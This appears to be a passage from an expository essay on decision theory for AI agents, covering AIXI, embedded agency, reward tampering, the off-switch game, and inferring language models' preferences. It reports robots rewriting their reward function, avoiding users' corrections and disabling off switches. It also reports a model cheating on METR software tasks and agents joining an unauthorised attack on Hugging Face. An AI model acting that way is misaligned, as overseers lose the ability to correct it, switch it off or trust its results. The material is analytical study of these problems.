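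Many systems in this family use rules where a POMDP uses numbers. Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, give each agent belief rules, such as "if I do this, that will follow", and desire rules ranked by priority. The agent compares decisions by the desires each leaves unsatisfied, and a higher-priority desire outweighs any number of lower ones. They prove that such an agent acts as if it were maximising the set of goals it achieves. This result resembles a representation theorem without probabilities or utilities.

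The simplicity limits what the agent can represent. In the tiger problem, an agent with the rule "if the sound comes from the left, the tiger is on the left" would open the right-hand door after one sound. It cannot distinguish a credence of 0.85 from one of 0.97, and that difference determines whether opening the door is worthwhile.

Dastani and van der Torre also include an initial decision, which represents the agent's prior intentions, and require every later decision to contain it. In the four-element model, these intentions remove options from the feasible set. That seems the right way to model them in most cases. An agent that could plan instantly and had complete, stable preferences would have no use for commitments, because unless it learned something new, it would still find its plan the best each time it reconsidered.

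Commitment is more useful to agents that lack these advantages. The agent that cannot compare the egg and the album can avoid losing a dollar by remembering what it has already turned down, and it would need that memory however much computing power it had. Ulysses needed the ropes because his preferences were about to change. In these cases an intention does more than save time, because it makes up for a gap or a shift in the agent's preferences, but it still doesn't determine what the agent wants or believes.

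### Agents that start without a model

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of its world, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn the transition probabilities as it goes. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, ask what such an agent should believe before it has seen anything. They allow for every environment that a computer program could produce. They require the agent to be consistent about bets, for instance by accepting two bets together if it would accept each alone, and prove that its decisions then fit a set of credences, rather than assuming credences from the start.

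They choose the starting credences by applying the principle of insufficient reason to the digits of a code. Each binary digit halves the weight, so a program of length $\ell$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and shorter programs get more weight. In their example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code's first digit separates vegetables from fruit and a second digit separates the two fruits, the carrot gets a credence of 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If the code has a single symbol for each object, all three get 1/3. The starting credences therefore depend on the choice of code, and nothing about the box favours one code over another.

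Sunehag and Hutter show how the same principles lead to AIXI, an ideal agent that updates these credences as it observes its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. AIXI takes "Look before you leap" to its limit by assigning a credence to every computable world before its first action. No computer can do this calculation exactly. Engineers more often train a neural network by trial and error, adjusting its internal numbers until its actions bring more reward. They choose the possible actions and the rewards, but may never write a belief into the network.

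### Does a trained agent contain a model of its world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses without representing anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, claim to prove that this approach has a limit, because an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its internal design.

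Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent and goes straight to find an engineer, we learn something about its chances of making the repair.

The proof uses many either-or goals of this kind. Suppose a robot's forward step succeeds with probability 0.7. We ask it to try ten steps and end with either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$, and to show by its first action which it is aiming for. When $r$ is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so the robot should aim for that. When $r$ is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so it should aim for that instead. An observer who sees an optimal robot switch to "at most $r$"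 when $r$ reaches 7 can work out that its step succeeds with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and longer sequences narrow this range.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues require only that the agent's probability of success be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for every goal up to depth $n$. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

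$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change and that the agent always sees the state.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. An agent that chooses once needs to know only which action is better. The umbrella agent, for example, takes the umbrella whether its credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.9, so its choice doesn't reveal which credence it has.

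They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it.

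Savage also derived beliefs from choices, but Richens and colleagues point out that his theorem may let us assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at its goals, so the model it recovers must be close to the truth. It also avoids the problem of the two umbrella agents, because the experimenter fixes the agent's preferences by setting its goal, and its choices can then reveal what it has learned.

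They may reveal less than the word "belief" suggests. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their definition of a world model is also narrow. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the results of actions.

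Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2, and to agents that cannot see the state. For agents that don't randomise, he also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent can be much less versatile than the original theorem required.

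His extension also shows that the theorem may involve very little planning. An agent in his proof can make one informed choice, about which of two outcomes is more likely, and then wander at random until the required events have happened. It can do this only because, unlike the agent listening at the doors, it is not penalized for taking longer. Cifuentes says that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

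He also notes that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent that sees nothing can achieve one without ever knowing it. If we instead state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, a blind agent can be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings. How much an agent has to learn about the world therefore depends both on its goals and on how well it performs.

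## What happens when an agent can alter its own options, beliefs or goals?

In the function $D$, the agent supplies the action from outside, and nothing can change what the agent can do, believes or wants. A real program runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on, so the program's actions can change the program itself, and other parts of the world can read or overwrite it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only on the screen, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no such function, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. AIXI, the ideal agent that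 assigns a credence to every computable world, is dualistic.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If we give it the function $D$, the choice is trivial. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has to work out the consequences for itself. It knows its own program and the program of its world, where it receives whatever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the 10.

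If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, though you would expect it to take the 10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$. Then the agent will find it and take the 5.
2. In that case, the first half of $P$ is true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is true as well, because logicians count "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
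3. So if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true. The agent can prove this, since it knows both programs.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of $P$ would imply $P$ can also prove $P$ itself.

If $\square$ means "it is provable that", Löb's theorem is

$$\square(\square P \to P) \to \square P.$$

$P$ therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5. It rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking the 10 would yield nothing, which is true only because it rejects the 10.

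An obvious objection is that this is the wrong kind of "if". When we say that taking the 10 would have brought ten dollars, we don't mean something that is true merely because nobody took it. Causal decision theory relies on conditionals about what would happen, which seem better suited. But this agent's action follows logically from its program, so it is logically impossible for it to take the other bill. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts of such conditionals don't cover impossible suppositions.

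Probabilities don't solve the problem either. Jeffrey's formula needs the probability of each state given the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, calculating those probabilities for taking the 10 means dividing zero by zero.

A little uncertainty about what the agent will do makes the division possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for a prize of 5 or right for a prize of 10, and is almost certain it will go left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that damage would cost it 100. It therefore values going right at 10 − 100 = −90. The agent always goes left and never discovers that it could have gone right undamaged and received 10.

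Engineers often make an agent try each action at random now and then so that it learns the results. This usually helps, as long as the agent can't predict when it will happen. But an action taken at random can have a different result from the same action taken regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The agent might get away with a single random theft, but it won't get the job if its program tells it to steal. As in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what someone else can predict about the agent.

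People have no trouble taking the 10, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how an agent inside the world should evaluate an action it will not take. They are not worried that future machines will take the smaller sum. When we write down a decision problem, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so we can put different agents in its place. An embedded agent has to make that separation itself.

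### A model that cannot contain its owner

An embedded agent also can't hold a complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent. If its memory has $n$ bits, recording the contents of that memory would take all $n$ and leave none for the rest of the world. The agent is therefore in what Savage called a large world, however fast it computes.

Sometimes no accurate model is possible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else. The map is part of the world it describes, and the route drawn on it affects where the road goes.

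If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, Bayes' rule still offers some guarantees. An agent that starts with a credence of 1/8 in a hypothesis will always assign the evidence at least 1/8 of the probability that the hypothesis assigned to it, so its predictions can't be much worse overall than those of the hypothesis. But its credences may swing back and forth forever, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

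AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI agent is therefore missing from AIXI's hypotheses, so theorems that assume the true environment is among them don't apply. A possible remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that does this and reports both positive and negative results.

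The same paper calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Without that assumption, an agent's actions can change its own goals.

### Rewriting the reward

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends working. It could instead spend the first step rewriting its reward function so that it gets a reward of 100 for each of the other nine, whatever it does.

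Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the robot's choice depends on which reward function it uses to score the future. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $R_t$ be the reward function in force at that step. When the robot makes a plan at step $k$, it could maximise either

$$\sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t).$$

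The first sum uses whatever reward function will be in force at each later step. It values rewriting at 900 and working at 10, so the robot rewrites. The second sum uses the present function throughout, which counts only work. After the rewrite, the robot would have no reason to work, so rewriting might be worth 0. Even if the robot carried on working out of habit, it would have lost a step and would score 9 instead of 10, so in either case it leaves its reward function alone.

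Everitt and colleagues trace the second design to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a similar result, that an agent which judges changes to itself by its present utility function will not choose to change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls an agent that uses the later function "hedonistic". The name seems fair because such an agent aims for high rewards, whereas the other aims for the things its rewards currently stand for.

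The second design has a drawback if the present reward function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that pushes objects around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the function. The robot can also reach controls that change the function directly.

| How the robot plans | What it does |
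|---|---|
| Scores the future by the later function | sets the controls to pay for both, and collects both |
| Scores by the present function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores by the present function and plans as if its behaviour would never change | lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

Like Ulysses, the robot that avoids the user judges its later conduct by its present preferences. This was prudent for Ulysses, but it is a serious fault in a machine with the wrong goal. The robot that ignores future changes does what the user wants, but for the same reason it will not protect a correct reward function from accidents. It also can't prepare for a correction, so it may push rocks into the goal area and have to remove them later.

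Even these results assume, among other things, that nothing else in the world responds to the reward function. If other agents could read it, the robot might rewrite it to look trustworthy.

### False readings

An agent that scores the future by its present reward function can still feed that function false information. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that earns its reward when its GPS shows that it has reached its destination. The car discovers a fault that makes the GPS show this wherever the car is, and it stops driving, even though its reward function is still exactly as the designer wrote it.

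One remedy is to base the reward on what the car believes instead of on the GPS reading. A car that knows the reading is false does not believe it has arrived, so it gets no reward. But an agent that can alter its own parts could let its rewards influence its beliefs, which would violate Aesop's principle.

The reward function also has to match the way the car encodes its beliefs. Suppose the car stores its beliefs as two numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means that it is 90% sure it has arrived. If further training reverses the order, the same numbers will mean that it is 90% sure it has not, and the old reward function will reward it for staying away. Everitt and colleagues show that the car need not have an incentive to cause such a change if it plans as if its way of forming beliefs will stay the same, though the change could still happen by accident.

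None of these designs helps a designer write a good reward function. Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the agent tries to do what the user intended, rather than treating the written function as its goal, and takes the user's corrections as evidence of that intention. It can't rewrite the user's intention, so it gains nothing by tampering and has a reason to seek corrections. But it may seek them too forcefully, for instance by interrogating the user, and it may ignore a good correction if its designer gave it a poor model of how users behave.

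### The off switch

A robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether uncertainty about what people want would remove this reason. In their game, the robot is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

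Let the action be worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and let being off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If the human knows what the action is worth, she will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot gains 4 by leaving her in control of the switch, because her decision gives it information it lacks. It needs no special respect for her authority to do this. If lightning instead had an even chance of switching the robot off, regardless of the action's worth, waiting would be worth only $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the robot should act at once.

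Now let $p$ be the robot's credence that the action is good, and let $e$ be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. Acting is worth $20p - 10$ and waiting is worth $10(p - e)$.

| Credence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Waiting is better than acting only if $e$ is less than $1 - p$, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted. A robot that is certain it should act gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes we would want the robot to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler on the way to preschool. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites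 a related result by Smitha Milli and colleagues, that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying her literally.

However, the robot makes this comparison with its own credences. Suppose it is 95% sure that the action is good when the evidence supports only 60%, and the human is wrong 10% of the time. The robot expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting, so it acts. At 60%, acting is worth only 2 and waiting is worth 5. The robot's overconfidence leads it to bypass the human when people most need the switch.

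Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it could disable the switch, find out the value for itself and then decide, it would get 6, compared with the 5 it gets by waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

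The original model of the off-switch game assumes that the human errs more often when less is at stake and that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Hesitant and undecided humans

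*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot learns what the human wants. The human compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her utilities from her answers. Her rationality is bounded, so she may answer wrongly when two risottos are almost equally good. The robot then decides whether to make a new recipe, make the usual one or let her choose.

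They prove that a robot certain of a human's utilities never defers to her if she makes such errors. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 of her comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred. They compare this robot to an ordinary neural network that gives no measure of its uncertainty. If asking her has any downside, however small, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a human who never errs, because it doesn't need the information.

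Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who can't rank the options. If two risottos are too similar for her to tell apart, she accepts both, and the value of deferring becomes a set of numbers. Suppose acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth either 1 or 3. The robot acts if it uses the lower number and defers if it uses the higher one, so its behaviour depends on a choice principle that the designer has to pick.

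The human may instead have several utilities, such as taste and health, with no fixed way of trading one for the other. If she is rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better when all her utilities are considered together. This result is weaker than the original because acting at once may also be undominated, in which case the robot has no reason to choose one over the other. Benavoli and colleagues expect that robots would defer more often in this setting, because several utilities are harder to learn than one, but they have not proved it.

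The off-switch game treats every failure to defer as disabling the switch. This is rather crude, since a robot could act without asking and still leave the switch working. Designers usually want something closer to the three requirements in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025): people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks the switch nor forces anyone to use it, and it otherwise does its job well. The robot in the off-switch game meets the first requirement only while it estimates that waiting is better.

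### What an agent may do and what it can do

The four-element model has no separate place for limits on what an agent may do, such as a designer's rule that a robot must not touch its off switch. The feasible set $A$ contains what the agent can do, whether or not anyone permits it. The designer can shrink $A$ by putting the switch out of reach, or worsen the consequences in $C$ by attaching a penalty to touching it.

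Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 if a parcel arrives on time. It has a 0.5 chance of succeeding by the stairs and a 0.9 chance by the staff lift, which its designer has told it not to use. The expected value is 5 for the stairs and 9 for the lift. If the instruction affects neither what the robot can do nor what it cares about, the robot takes the lift.

A penalty lowers the value of taking the lift. If the designer catches the robot one time in four, the penalty has to be above 16 to make the stairs better, since $9 - 0.25 \times 16 = 5$. But the penalty also gives the robot a reason to avoid being caught. A robot that is unsure what people want, like the one in the off-switch game, might instead take the instruction as evidence that using the lift is bad for them, which would also lower the value of a consequence.

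Locking the lift is more reliable, provided the lock holds. But removing an action from $A$ is harder when that action is a combination of ordinary ones. The robot needs to press buttons and go through doors to do its job, so the designer can't remove those movements just because some sequence of them leads into the staff lift. Any such sequence that the designer didn't think of remains in the feasible set.

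The same gap affects how people measure what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using disallowed strategies as cheating, and it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

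| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives credit only for permitted solutions, while counting them as successes gives credit for anything that worked. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. The amount of cheating may also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

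An agent can also recognise a limit and still cross it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. It describes agents that took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

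## Can preferences and beliefs be read off a language model?

An agent that recognises a limit and crosses it anyway may not care about the limit, or it may care but be bad at acting on what it cares about. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent we interpret from the outside, including a language model.

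### Separating what an agent wants from how it chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what it wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes the choice principle and every bias or mistake in applying it. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and must infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

The umbrella agent scores taking the umbrella at 7.4 and leaving it at 7.0, and it takes the umbrella. At least three accounts fit this choice:

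| What it wants | How it chooses | Take | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | picks the highest score | 7.4 | 7.0 | take |
| $-u$ | picks the lowest score | −7.4 | −7.0 | take |
| nothing | follows a fixed list of actions | 0 | 0 | take |

In the second account, the agent prefers getting soaked but always chooses the option it scores lowest. Watching it for longer doesn't help us choose between the accounts, because they predict the same choice in every problem. When the forecast improves and the scores become 7.8 for taking the umbrella and 9.0 for leaving it, the maximiser of $u$ leaves it because 9.0 is higher, and the minimiser of $-u$ leaves it because −9.0 is lower. The rival descriptions with credences of 0.3 and 6/13 agreed about which consequences were better, but these two accounts rank them in opposite orders.

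Choices alone do not rule out any goal. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can hand over the umbrella or hide it, and scores 1 for doing what the agent wants and −1 for doing the opposite. If the helper can't tell $u$ from $-u$, it can toss a coin, which on average scores 1 less than the right action. Any other policy loses more than that under one of the two accounts, and the largest possible loss is 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for every policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

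Preferring the simplest account hardly helps to choose between the first and the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and going from the first account to the second takes only two minus signs. With real people, the true account is probably far from the simplest, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account has to include such facts and separate them from what the person wants, whereas an account on which people want to do exactly what they do needs only a record of their behaviour.

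Simplicity depends on the choice of code, as do Sunehag and Hutter's starting credences, so Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result only for programming languages they consider reasonable. They conjecture but do not prove that the true account is complex.

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, for example about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Anyone who attributes preferences to a language model also needs such assumptions, but it is less clear which ones are suitable.

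### What would the elements be?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To write a reply, the computer picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of writing, then usually adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. Unlike the designer of the tiger agent, they never write down utilities or credences.

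The feasible set could contain tokens, whole replies or tool calls (commands to other programs, such as a web search). A model with 50,000 tokens to choose from has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token replies. What counts as a preference depends on which of these we treat as the options. A model that answers "A" to every question has a firm preference among tokens, but it may have none between the outcomes that "A" and "B" stand for.

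The choice principle includes the method of picking tokens. The model gives each token a score, and the computer usually samples at random in proportion to an exponential of the score. If we treat the scores as utilities, the probability of picking option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{u(a')/T}}.$$

The user or developer can often change the number $T$, called the temperature. With utilities of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the better option has a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Economists and computer scientists use the same formula to describe people who usually choose well but sometimes slip. An umbrella agent that sampled its actions at a temperature of 1 would take the umbrella only 60% of the time, because 7.4 is so close to 7.0.

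Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser chooses. If the agent samples its actions instead, the better action becomes much more likely, and the umbrella's share in this example would rise from 60% to 98%. Dividing the temperature by ten has the same effect, so we can't tell from an agent's choices whether it has strong preferences and follows them carelessly or weak ones and follows them carefully. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because a temperature of −1 with utilities of $-u$ gives the same probabilities as a temperature of 1 with $u$.

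It is also unclear who holds the preferences. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. The opening instructions outline the character, and the conversation then adds to or replaces that outline. The training text, which includes many novels, screenplays and interviews, supplies the rest. Given the right prompt, a chatbot will play a rejected lover because love triangles are a familiar plot. If it then begs the user to leave a spouse, we learn what the character wants, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the program wants it too.

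*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports some evidence for this picture. Influence functions estimate which training passages most affected a given answer. In two conversations, an early AI assistant spoke as an AI hostile to human interests, and the most influential passages were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. This suggests that the assistant was imitating descriptions of such machines, though the paper notes that many mechanisms could produce role-playing.

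### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could summarise language models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, one of 18 open-source or five proprietary models had to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, and in most experiments asked each question ten times, to estimate the probability that the model would pick one outcome over the other.

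They then assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of each model's answers and checked how well the fitted values predicted the rest.

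The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Larger models also gave fewer circular answers. The largest models' answers were highly consistent, with fewer than 1% of triples forming a cycle, compared with 25% for an agent answering at random. Even an agent with a transitive ranking can produce cycles if it samples its answers. For example, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, answering each of the three questions once would produce a cycle about 13% of the time.

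More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

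A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot decline to rank two outcomes, so the method partly builds in the completeness it finds. Mazeika and colleagues do look for indifference. When they offered OpenAI's model GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as indifference, and treating it as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

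This evidence does not distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A one-dollar increase could distinguish them, but a $7,000 increase is too large.

The fitted utilities may also belong to a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The default assistant's ranking may therefore be as consistent as they found and still describe only one of the characters the model can play.

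### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether five leading models gave the same answers when only the format of a question changed. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the models replied with either a number or the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries surveyed was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

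They also asked the models to choose between pairs of job cover letters with the same content but different cultural tones, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating had a large effect when the letters differed in how much they emphasized the long term, and almost none when they differed in the attitude to hierarchy they expressed.

Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability. When they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options, GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated. One reason for the difference is that they averaged over both orders of the options, which removes one source of variation that Khan and colleagues measured. Another may be that a list containing both a kayak and an asteroid strike is easy to rank roughly. A model can always put the asteroid near the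 bottom and still rank close outcomes inconsistently, and most answers to an opinion survey are close.

The two teams disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues compared the same countries in pairs and gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option every time, but unequal preferences reappeared when they removed it.

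Khan and colleagues argue that the forced answers are products of the test rather than stable preferences inside the model. That is plausible, but "no preference" could also be a product of the test, since developers train chatbots to avoid offensive answers. Offering different numbers of lives would help test this. An agent that is indifferent between saving one American and one Japanese person, and thinks more lives are better, should prefer saving two Americans to saving one Japanese person. The ten-to-one rate implies that GPT-4o would save the one Japanese person if forced to choose. If it still answered "no preference" when allowed to, it would be declining to compare the lives rather than valuing them equally.

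A model asked to play a character won't necessarily express that character's preferences either. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the gap between the models' answers and those of real people was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. A prompt optimised by a program reduced this to 1.94. Even then, people from another country were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing its citizens.

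Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rises with capability, so neither study's figures should be applied to newer models without new tests.

### What models say and what they do

A language model can make choices by acting as well as by answering questions. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what three of Anthropic's Claude models said they liked with what they did in a simple virtual building. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often mentioned topics such as consciousness and understanding, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 spread its answers more evenly.

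The building had four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room's letters were about the model's favourite topics, and the other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait. In one set of sessions, it explored freely. In a second set, it was given 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay 20 to enter the favourite room but only 2 to enter the criticism room. In a third set, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

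| Average letters read per session | Free: favourite, criticism | Costs: favourite, criticism | Rewards: favourite, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

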